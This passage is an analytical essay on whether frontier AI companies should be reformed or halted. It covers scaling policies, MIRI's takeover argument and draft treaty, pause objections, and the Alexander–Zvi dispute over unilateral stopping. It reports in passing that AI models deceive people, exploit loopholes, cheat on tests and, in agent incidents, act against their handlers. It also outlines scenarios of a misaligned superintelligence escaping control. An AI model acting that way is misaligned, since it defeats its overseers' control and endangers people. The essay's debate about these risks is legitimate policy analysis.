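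The requests also depended on tests giving clear results. Hubinger expected most of the early work to be showing that models were too weak to be dangerous, which was easier with the models of 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its newest model was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks he was wrong to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to avoid causing serious risk, but late enough for its warnings to persuade governments.

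Anthropic's strict promise made it harder to test its models honestly. Under its old policy, as most people understood it, if a model crossed the next threshold, the company had to protect the model's parameters from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the threshold within two years. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy.

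Hubinger had seen an advantage in applying the strictest conditions only to future models, because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones. By 2026 those models were close, and Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound by the conditions.

Karnofsky therefore now wants companies to set targets they can reach, just as he thinks a runner will go faster trying to beat a personal best than trying for the world record. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, along with reports on the current level of risk. Karnofsky hopes other companies will copy these documents, so that outsiders can compare them and shame the companies with poor ones. He concedes that nothing in the policy forces the documents to be good.

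One critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that voluntary ways of gathering information would not stop companies from training more powerful models, which is what they most want to do. That is a fair objection to the new version. A risk report could expose a dangerous plan, but Hubinger had been able to describe scaling policies as a kind of pause because of the promise to stop.

### From company practice to law

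Hubinger favored starting with companies mainly because governments might follow them. Once most companies had a scaling policy, a government would face a familiar problem, a few reckless firms in an otherwise compliant industry, and would know how to solve it. He also cited research on US presidents to argue that political success tends to bring more success, so early wins would give safety advocates more influence.

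He hoped researchers would eventually understand the inner workings of models well enough to rule out that a model was deceiving its developers. Governments would then require developers to pass this check before scaling up any model that might be capable of taking over. If the science was not ready, companies would have to stop scaling and move resources to that research. Christiano agreed that voluntary policies could not replace law, and said he would have had serious reservations if he thought they would make regulation harder to pass.

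Campos doubted that there was time. He asked for an example of an industry that had greatly tightened its standards within about five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes. He also expected companies to lobby for a weak version and lawmakers to accept it, because it seemed to offer safety without slowing anything down. Hubinger replied in the comments that he too thought the existing policies were insufficient, but that the main question was whether putting them into law would make better laws easier to pass later. He thought it would, and expected many more chances to legislate as AI became more important to the economy.

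By the start of 2025, a reader reviewing *RSPs are pauses done right* saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies soon, and doubted that US law would enforce the policies even if they did. A year later a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, evidently Hubinger himself, wrote that the policies were now extremely unlikely to become regulation, so people should put less weight on his original argument. He added that Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency instead.

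Karnofsky thinks the route from company policy to law has partly worked. Much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing consists of requiring companies to have something like a scaling policy, but he sees little sign of laws that demand specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in stated circumstances. He concludes that lawmakers most readily require what companies already do, so reformers should first get companies to do more.

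Another commenter thought he was underselling the law. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies may go ahead only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, and New York has passed a law like California's on safety frameworks. But the commenter pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to change its framework so that following it no longer meant keeping binding commitments. Reformers have had more success making frameworks compulsory than controlling what companies put in them.

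### Does public pressure produce only appearances?

Some people who favour a conditional pause, triggered by tests, oppose public campaigns for an immediate one. In the community's 2023 debate on pausing, one of them guessed that a mass campaign could explain its demand in only about five words, so the public would end up asking for a blanket pause. Companies would then have to satisfy people who could not tell good safety work from bad, and at worst compliance and public relations departments would replace safety teams. This writer thought that the best alignment research happened inside the leading companies, that its quality was hard to explain to outsiders, and that this danger outweighed the benefits of a campaign.

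Politicians might respond similarly. The same writer compared AI to environmental policy, where governments have banned plastic straws while campaigners opposed nuclear power. In the writer's hypothetical example, the public turns against one common training method, lawmakers restrict it, and companies switch to recursive self-improvement, which is more dangerous.

The usual reply is that radical public demands can help moderates negotiate. The writer agreed that this had worked for other movements, but only where the right policy was fairly clear. The writer also called the extra pressure to act a huge advantage of public campaigns. The evidence that companies would focus on appearances was thin, consisting mainly of the observation that they already planned some public statements around how people worried about catastrophe would react.

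The same concern applies to reformists. Karnofsky originally hoped that scaling policies would make companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own published standards, but a company can also avoid embarrassment by appearing to meet them. Reformists can answer that experts who read a risk report closely are harder to fool than the public. Karnofsky wants pressure that responds to what companies actually do, but he also says that the pressure on other companies to write good reports will depend on how worried people are about AI in general. Public campaigns are one way to raise that worry. Hubinger welcomed pause advocacy for building public support for regulation, though he thought its demands were too vague.

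### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed a pause even if campaigners could win one. She argued that alignment researchers learn by trying ideas on real systems and seeing what fails. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thought their theories from those years had contributed little and often misled people. A pause would restrict them to models no stronger than GPT-4, and she expected that plausible errors would again go uncorrected.

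She also feared that if chips and methods kept improving during a pause, developers could suddenly train far more capable systems when it ended, and a few AIs might gain immense power before anyone could learn from smaller failures. During the pause, research would move to countries with looser rules or to illegal labs, which would probably take less care over safety.

Belrose's point about research was weaker than it looked even in 2023, since Karnofsky thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. It is weaker still now, because a pause in late 2026 would leave researchers with models that write most of a leading company's code. Belrose could answer that each stronger generation brings new problems that only experiments on that generation will reveal, but that argument would rule out a pause at any level of capability. One critic also questioned whether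 the progress she praised was real, writing that training a model to behave well only makes it play a nicer character, without changing its goals.

A pause that covered chip production, as both Karnofsky and Christiano preferred, would reduce the sudden jump Belrose feared when the pause ended. It would be harder to stop research from moving abroad. Another contributor to the debate accused her of attacking a temporary pause in a few countries, when the actual proposal was for governments to begin monitoring large computing clusters while they negotiated international limits. He cited the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as evidence that governments can agree to give up a profitable technology. Belrose answered that calling a national pause a stopgap did not make a global one likely to follow.

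Reformists who fear catastrophe often borrow her claim that a pause would help the least careful developers, but they don't share her estimate of the danger. In the comments on her essay, she put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%, and the chance that enforcing a global pause would lead to tyranny, if the pause worked, at 30–40%. With those figures, the pause is clearly the greater danger. But much of Karnofsky's range for misaligned AI, 10% to 90%, is above her figure for tyranny, so even someone who accepted her fears about enforcement could reasonably prefer the pause.

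## The case that no company should build frontier systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think catastrophe is almost certain if the companies succeed in building superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out MIRI's argument at length. They mean the title literally for any company using anything like present methods.

Other abolitionists fear that a race to superintelligence would cause a war between nuclear powers or leave one person in charge of the world. Others think it is wrong to gamble with people's lives without their agreement, even if the odds are good. Someone who finds MIRI too pessimistic about alignment can still accept any of these arguments.

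### Why MIRI expects the first attempt to fail

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow AI rather than craft it, because nobody designs the drives that come out of training. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. They compare this with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar because sweet food carried energy. Once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of AI, whose goals might fit its developers' wishes well until it had the power to satisfy those goals in some other way.

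A superintelligence with strange goals could be dangerous to people without hating them, because they use land and energy that it could use for something else and might build a rival to it. In his 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky compared such a system to an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people. He did not expect it to stay inside computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins from emailed DNA sequences.

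Developers would also get only one attempt. They can test their methods on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but must then rely on the same methods with AI that is strong enough to do it. Any important difference between the two that nobody foresaw could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot repair after launch and sometimes lose even though they understand the physics well. Yudkowsky returned to the point in a May 2026 post, "Irretrievability", which Shapira (2026) discussed on his show in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction*.

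The companies usually answer that AI will help solve the problem. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people could not rely on a weaker one. They think the field is closer to alchemy than to engineering, because its practitioners have methods they hope will work but no theory for predicting whether they will.

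If all this is right, it hardly matters how careful a company is. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company has a 98% chance of killing everyone and a careful one has a 96% chance. Replacing the careless company with the careful one would be an improvement, but both would be far too dangerous to allow. Only someone who thinks that present methods, used well, would probably work can expect Christiano's tenfold reduction in risk.

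### Where critics attack MIRI's argument

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, pointed out that Yudkowsky formed his views in the 2000s with hand-coded AI in mind and later reached the same conclusion about neural networks. Today's models learn from text that people wrote, and Collier thought this might count against MIRI's argument because the text carries human values and ways of thinking into the model.

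A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. The employee argued that building a powerful system that doesn't care about people is many times easier than building one that does, whatever it is made of, and that neural networks make matters worse because nobody understands them. The employee added that current models already deceive people and exploit loopholes in their instructions, as MIRI had predicted.

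That is decent evidence that present methods are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI's critics are right to separate this narrower claim from the claim that alignment is hard, because an AI could have flawed goals and still leave people alive. MIRI's staff also argue against that possibility, but their arguments concern systems that nobody has built.

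Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, rejects this view entirely. He regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, perhaps more so, and thinks people should manage its risks as they do those of other sciences. People have mostly done that by having accidents and learning from them. He and MIRI disagree about whether they could do the same with superintelligence.

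Recent events don't settle whether frontier companies should be reformed or stopped. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* traces the alarm that spread in September 2026 to incidents in which AI agents did things their handlers had not intended, such as the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An abolitionist can ask why anyone would let companies that lost control of these agents build stronger ones. A reformist can reply that people survived this failure and that companies learn from such failures. It is unclear whether those lessons will still apply to a system that could prevent anyone from learning afterwards.

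### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement that would put their conclusion into practice. The US and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence until people could develop it safely. Member governments would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twenty times the 10²⁴ limit, so the ban would cover every later frontier model. People could keep using existing AI applications.

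A limit on computing power stops working if researchers find ways to build equally capable systems with less of it. The draft agreement would therefore have governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This would be the harshest part for scientists, because it would make some ideas illegal to work on.

Limits on training are easier to check than limits on research, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and move any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, into registered sites where inspectors could monitor their use. Research leaves much less physical evidence, so governments would have to rely on intelligence services, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. Countries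 that refused to join and kept building could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force.

The researchers acknowledge that under the agreement the world would give up useful abilities that stronger AI might have had, and the US would give up its technological lead. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets and that industry and the financial markets would lose money. They think the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but fewer than the present course does. They believe it would work if governments adopted it now, but that the political will is missing and new training methods could weaken it.

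### The three filters

Alex Amadori of ControlAI thinks most plans for surviving superintelligence would fail even if alignment turned out to be easy. In *The Three Filters* (2026), he asks whether a plan would prevent a war between nuclear powers, a misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a permanent dictatorship. These are his own views, which he says mostly overlap with his employer's.

In his account, competition drives all of these dangers. Anyone who built a superintelligence and kept control of it would have an advantage nobody could ever overcome. Every competitor therefore has a reason to take risks with safety and a stronger reason to stop the others.

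Amadori criticises Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the US to win the race, for assuming that rival states would stop at spying and covert sabotage. He writes that an adversary's superintelligence would be as bad for a government as the destruction of its major cities. He is "very confident" that a superpower expecting to lose would turn to open acts of war. It might attack the other country's electrical grid, back a coup or invade, and he sees no strong reason to think the fighting would stop short of nuclear weapons.

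The history of the atomic bomb is a reason to be less confident. Only the US had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and neither it nor the Soviet Union started a preventive war. Amadori could answer that the Soviet Union could expect to build its own bomb, whereas the loser of a race to superintelligence would never catch up. That difference is real, but it also means that his scenario has no precedent, so "very confident" is too strong.

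His case for expecting misaligned AI also differs from MIRI's. He thinks competing companies will make their systems only as safe as customers need them to be. A software engineer will use a model that sometimes cheats on tests if the engineer usually catches the cheating, and the company fixes the failures users report. But when a model first takes over AI research, there will be no reports to learn from, and everyone will have to hope that its good behaviour on ordinary jobs carries over.

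Amadori goes further and says that all alignment work is capabilities work. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models more obedient but also much more useful, and he thinks that on balance it made them more dangerous. Engineers can measure ability and have machines improve it automatically, while judging whether a change made a model safer still takes a thoughtful person. This explains why safety might fall behind, but the word "all" is hard to defend, because Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons don't make its models more capable.

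He also does not trust a careful company to use an aligned superintelligence well. He argues that the company's government would take over the project before it was finished, probably for the military. If the government was slow, a foreign state would steal the work or a manipulative executive would gain control of it. Whoever ended up with the system could establish a singleton, a single authority with permanent control over the world. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The Three Filters* estimated that Anthropic was still at least a year from reaching the fourth of five standard levels of protection against theft. If he is right, people who want safety-minded companies to keep a lead have no reason to expect that the careful people would still be in charge at the end.

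Amadori proposes raising public awareness of the danger and building enough international coordination to stop or slow the work. That remedy has to pass his tests too. Inspectors with authority over the world's most powerful chips would have a lot of power, and Belrose feared that enforcing a global pause could lead to tyranny. But the inspectors would not have a superintelligence, so people would have a better chance of removing them.

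### Risk without agreement

Some objections to the companies would remain even if the risk were low. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The staff and investors of AI companies have chosen to take part, but about eight billion other people have not. Even a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

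Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has made the same argument against MIRI. In its earlier years MIRI hoped to build an aligned AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she accuses Yudkowsky of never asking himself whether it was acceptable "to just usurp the entire world".

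Liron Shapira, her interviewer, replied that Yudkowsky had already allowed for consent. Under Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Elmore has the stronger argument. An AI's estimate of what people would agree to is not their agreement, just as a surgeon who correctly guesses what a patient would have wanted has not obtained the patient's consent.

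But societies accept many risks that not everyone has agreed to. People who live near a nuclear reactor did not each approve it, but an elected government set the limits and licensed the plant, and they can vote that government out. If a public process of this kind is enough, the consent argument is an objection to companies deciding by themselves how much risk everyone should bear, but not to building superintelligence after the public has approved it. An international project would need approval in many countries. The argument fits FLI's proposed prohibition well, because the public would have a say in ending it, but it doesn't fit Stop AI's permanent ban, which no vote could end.

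People who might die of a disease that AI could have cured have not agreed to a halt either. Abolitionists who rely on consent therefore need to hold that putting someone in danger is worse than failing to rescue them. Most people believe something like this. Few would let a doctor test a dangerous drug on strangers without their consent, even if the test might save more patients than it put at risk.

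### Who would be in charge of an aligned superintelligence?

Even if a company solved alignment and the public approved the project, somebody would still have to decide what the system should do. If the system obeyed one person or a small group, they would have the absolute power that Amadori fears. If it made the important decisions itself, people would have handed their future to it, which critics call "handoverism".

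The leaders of the companies say they don't want to hand society over to AI either. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept such a "handover". Common Dreams reported that he thought a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to act differently. Amodei responded to similar accusations by saying that giving AI the power to govern would be a terrible idea and that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI.

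It is unclear how this would work. Wang himself raised the possibility of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Voters and officials could keep the legal right to overrule such a system, but they would depend on it to explain what would happen if they did, and might come to approve whatever it recommended. Using only weaker systems would avoid this problem, but it would require a limit on progress that every company and country obeyed, which is close to what abolitionists are asking for.

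The lack of a plan is a reason to wait until someone has a good one, but it doesn't show that no good plan exists. Reformists can argue that people will learn to govern more powerful systems by governing weaker ones first.

### Objections to a halt

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asked people who feared that someone would build a machine that would seize the world to consider preventing anyone from building it. She thought this was an obvious alternative to building a better-behaved machine first. People who have considered a halt and still object mostly worry about who would cheat, whether the halt would ever end, what would happen afterward, and what the world would lose in the meantime.

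In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that if the leading companies paused, those behind would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company. His argument works against a pause by the leaders alone, but an agreement like MIRI's would bind the trailing companies too.

A government that cheated or refused to sign would be harder to handle. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a partial answer. Chip makers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, explained the idea to Nautilus. A pause of perhaps ten years would then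 depend less on voluntary compliance. The researchers argue that this could work because so few companies control the supply of advanced chips. Governments would still have to deal with the training chips already in data centres, and the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation.

Another objection to a halt is that the US would lose its lead. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lead worthless because nobody could use a misaligned superintelligence as a weapon. The objection is stronger if alignment is feasible, because the winner would then gain real power.

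Belrose feared that computing power would pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended. Producing only inference chips during the pause would limit that jump, since the stock of chips suited to training would not grow. MIRI's draft also restricts research on methods.

The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears almost the opposite. On this account, AI's rapid progress comes mainly from rising investment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. The two fears are hard to combine, because if investment collapsed, companies would not be buying large stocks of chips to use when the pause ended.

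Some opponents of a pause worry that it would never end. They point to human cloning and embryo gene editing, which many countries banned with no plan to lift the bans. wolajacy expects the same to happen with AI and considers a world that never builds superintelligence worse than one that runs a moderate risk of extinction.

But wolajacy accepts that cheaper and faster chips would keep pushing AI forward in the long run, even without the investment boom. That is a much better reason to predict a delay than a permanent stop. Cheaper chips would also make a ban harder to enforce with each decade. And scientists have ended a halt before. In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on safety rules the following year and resumed the work. But that halt was small and voluntary, and the researchers wanted to continue. A large inspection agency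 might find reasons to keep itself in business, so the agreement would need achievable conditions for ending it.

**The loss of AI's benefits.** Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants AI to advance faster because he expects it to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. People who favour a halt often answer that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with extinction. Whether they are right depends on how much benefit a halt would forgo and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction.

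About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of those alive. The assumption most favourable to Barnett is that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then lose as many living people's lives, on average, as a 0.75% risk of extinction. If only people alive today count, a ten-year halt is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points. That is a modest requirement for someone who shares Irving's estimate of 50%. No ten-year halt could meet it for someone who puts the total risk at 5%, although a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed about a sixth of that risk.

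These figures overstate the harm of a halt, because superintelligence would not end all death in a day and medicine would keep improving in the meantime. For anyone who also counts future generations, a decade's delay does very little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent all of their lives. Barnett refuses to count them this way, and notes that people almost never do so in arguments about anything other than AI.

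*AI pause can be the best course of action*, a post on an effective altruist forum, argued similarly that something has gone wrong if people think a pause makes sense only when the risk is above 50%. One reader replied that even with a 5% risk it was better to wait before calling for a pause. If campaigners demanded one and GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 then came out without disaster, the reader argued, the idea would be a laughing stock by the time anyone needed it. GPT-5 and GPT-6 have since come out, and the idea has not been discredited. In November 2026 the US representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

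Decker would also wait, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. *AI pause the case for ASAP* responds to such views by arguing that stopping takes time and that an early pause would make later ones more likely. The agreements in MIRI's draft would probably take years to negotiate, so even someone who shared Decker's forecast would have reason to start negotiating now.

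### If alignment is only moderately hard

Someone might think that a careful company has about a 10% chance of failing to align its first superintelligence. This person should reject MIRI's conclusion that better practice makes almost no difference, because safer development could save a great many lives in expectation. But a first failure could still be irreversible, so this person has good reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety than companies now offer.

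The danger of war doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, so long as governments believe a rival could succeed. Dictatorship becomes more likely as alignment gets easier, because a dictator would want a superintelligence that reliably obeys. Both concerns depend on superintelligence giving its owner overwhelming power. The consent argument would hold even if it didn't, because that argument requires only a serious risk to people who had no say in it.

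All three favour having governments agree on limits that the public can approve, instead of leaving decisions to individual companies. They don't require a long halt. By the arithmetic above, at a 10% risk and counting only people alive today, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile only if it removed three quarters of the danger, and a two-year halt only if it removed about 15%. Someone with these views could reasonably support a short global pause, oppose Stop AI's permanent ban, and press the companies to be more careful in the meantime.

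## Why similar fears lead to opposite advice, and the dispute over stopping alone

Someone who puts the risk at 10% can both support a short global pause and press the companies to be more careful. But campaigners have limited time and donors have limited money, and work towards one goal can set back the other. Two people who fear the same catastrophe may therefore give opposite advice, because they disagree about how likely a halt is, how much safer the companies could become, and what a failed campaign would do.

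### An illustrative model

Let a be the chance that governments or companies halt frontier development. The risk of catastrophe is h if they do and r if they don't. The total risk is then

a·h + (1 − a)·r

Reformists try to lower r. If they lower it by Δr, the improvement counts only where no halt comes. Their work may also change the chance of a halt by a small amount, ε. An alarming test result might help to persuade governments, while a good safety grade might make a company look too respectable to stop. Altogether, reform work lowers the total risk by about

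(1 − a)·Δr + ε·(r − h)

Abolitionists try to raise a, by an amount Δa. Their campaign may also add some risk, δ, where no halt comes, for instance by persuading the most careful researchers to leave the companies. Work for a halt therefore lowers the total risk by about

Δa·(r − h) − (1 − a)·δ

Suppose the chance of a halt is 10%, the risk under a halt is 5%, a campaign can raise the chance of a halt by 5 percentage points, and reform work lowers it by 1 point. These numbers are made up to show how the model works, and nobody has measured any of them.

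| | r is 25%, and reform can lower it by 5 points | r is 95%, and reform can lower it by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk at the start | 0.230 | 0.860 |
| Reduction from reform work | 0.043 | 0 |
| Reduction from halt work, if δ is 0 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Reduction from halt work, if δ is 0.02 | −0.008 | 0.027 |

At 25%, reform work removes about four times as much risk as halt work. At 95%, reform work removes 0.9 points of risk by making the companies safer but adds 0.9 points by making a halt less likely, so it has no net effect. The chance of a halt and the skill at campaigning for one are the same in both columns.

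The size of Δr matters as much as the size of r. Someone who put r at 25% but thought reform could remove only 1 point would value reform work at 0.7 points and halt work at 1 point. A person can therefore favour a halt without being very pessimistic about AI if they doubt that companies will change much. MIRI's staff have both a high r and a low Δr because they think any first attempt with present methods will probably fail.

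The harm term, δ, divides people more sharply. At 25%, a campaign for a halt does more harm than good once δ exceeds about 1.1 points. At 95%, the threshold is 5 points. Pessimists can think a campaign is worthwhile even if it does a lot of damage to the companies' safety work, so warnings about that damage rarely persuade them.

People also disagree about h. If a halt would never end, and that would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, as wolajacy believes, then h could be larger than r, and even a successful campaign would do harm. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says there is little risk of an extremely long halt. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

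### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, which set off the dispute in autumn 2026, mostly argues that δ is large. Under SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), companies, staff and countries should stop whether or not others do. By the definition Zvi quotes, employees who take alignment seriously should quit whether they work on safety or on making models more capable. Alexander complained that people who held these views had no plan for what would happen if the race went on without them.

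Few supporters of a pause had talked this way in the spring. In Alexander's March 2026 dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, the supporter keeps proposing a deal with China and says a unilateral pause wouldn't work, but the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause anyway. If campaigners now ask for unilateral stops, the opponent's criticism becomes fair, which is one way SURA could hurt the chances of a treaty.

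Alexander sorts plans into two classes. Plan A merges several routes to a global pause from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and Plan C covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the version of Plan C that Alexander hopes for in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In this version, companies that care about alignment first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

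According to Zvi's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify an agreement, while Plan C needs companies whose staff and leaders take alignment seriously, and so depends on those people staying. Because he expects Plan A to fail, he thinks most of the futures that turn out well will do so through Plan C. He held a similar view before the dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), he called it reasonable for protesters to ask the companies for a mutual pause, but thought a pause so unlikely that the protests would mainly raise awareness.

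His estimates put him near the left-hand column of the table. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, he put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and gave "a really good Plan C+" a more than 90% chance of working. If r is 25% on average and about 10% when Plan C goes very well, a campaign that made this good version ten percentage points less likely would raise r by at least 1.5 points. That is more than the 1.1 points at which halt work starts to do harm in the model, so with these numbers Alexander would be right to oppose the campaign. But he would need some reason to think that SURA does that much damage, which neither he nor anyone else had measured.

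Anthropic had used similar reasoning about itself. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported the company's warning in June that slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going.

### Zvi's reply

In his reply of 2 November, Zvi accepts more of this than his tone suggests. He agrees that Plan A will probably fail and that much of the hope therefore lies in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would wreck Plan C if everyone followed it, but thinks the effect of a few more people following it is unclear and probably good for both plans.

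The effect of quitting depends on how many people do it. If every worried researcher left Anthropic, nobody inside would argue for caution. If ten left, the company would lose some good safety work, and the public might hear ten warnings. Alexander's argument is strongest against SURA as a rule for the whole community, and much weaker as advice to one person considering quitting. Zvi adds that supporting a pause while preparing the fallback may be the right strategy for the world as a whole without being right for every person or group, since some people can specialise.

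Zvi also explains how someone could reasonably put r at 90% or more. Companies might solve alignment and still have disastrous plans for what to do with the aligned systems. Or the usual strategy, which he describes as patching together enough stopgaps that AI can take over alignment research, might be sound but the labs might carry it out badly. He is unsure that this strategy works even if carried out well. He does not commit to such a high number, and says he is very uncertain.

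Zvi and Alexander differ most over whether a calculation like the one above should settle the matter. Many of Alexander's opponents think it is wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever a rival would do. The calculation leaves out this objection because it includes only outcomes. According to Zvi, Alexander tried to weaken the objection by comparing working at a lab to using its products, since customers also pay for frontier AI. Zvi was appalled by the comparison. He says he is not a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules rather than results, but he thinks people who build dangerous AI for good reasons should admit they are doing something wrong.

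Zvi has the stronger argument here, because a senior researcher may add a lot to a company's progress, while a subscriber adds almost nothing. But some researchers at these companies work only on safety. Someone who designs tests for dangerous abilities helps build the product in a much weaker sense, yet SURA's advice to quit applies to that person too.

### How much lead is there to spend?

Plan C works only if the careful companies are far enough ahead to stop and still finish first. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Alexander that he found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

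The real lead may be shorter than that. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A month later, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on one index that combines many tests and trailed it by three points on another. These scores are only a rough guide, since companies may have better unreleased models, but they make a one-year lead between the two companies hard to believe.

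Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks such leads are far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the US is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research.

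A short lead is a problem for Plan C, but it also undermines the main objection to stopping alone. If a few months are too little to solve alignment, a company that gives up those months loses little safety, so δ is small. Alexander's argument works only if companies can do a great deal with a short lead.

They might be able to, if AI systems take over most alignment research and do years of work in months. Anthropic's strategy rests on the premise that skill and care can make that much difference. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei as writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which in the model means a very large Δr. Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland's estimate is also a judgement, but acting on his conclusion is safer, because a company that wrongly expects to finish in six months may have no time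 left to correct the mistake.

Anthropic's statements about the value of being first are hard to reconcile. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi goes through a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, one of which concerns the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Zvi notes that Amodei, in his November essay, admits that a company can lead by example from second place. Both could be true, because a company can set a good example without a lead but can't use a lead it doesn't have. Anthropic would then need to say whether it is relying on its example or its lead when it decides how fast to go.

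### A pause with a way out

Irving answered Alexander the day after Zvi did. He argued that *Against SURA* attacked a weak version of stopping alone, though it acknowledged deep in the post that there were others. Irving's version is the limited pause that a company ends if nobody follows. The company would also offer to adjust its definition of the pause over time to suit other companies and countries that want to join.

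This changes δ a great deal. A company that stops for good may leave the field to careless rivals, but one that pauses for two months loses only about two months. If r is 25% and such a pause would raise it by 0.2 percentage points if nobody followed, the pause would be worth trying if it raised the chance of a global halt by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Many people who reject SURA could accept a pause on those terms, including people who share most of Alexander's estimates.

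Alexander's second choice, after a global pause, is for the careful companies to work out a pause together. Irving disputes that getting each of them to promise to stop if the others do would be easier than getting one to stop alone. A company that made such a promise would later have to judge whether the others had met the condition, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about its rivals' motives. Irving doubts that companies act on such evidence, whereas any company can decide for itself to stop a training run.

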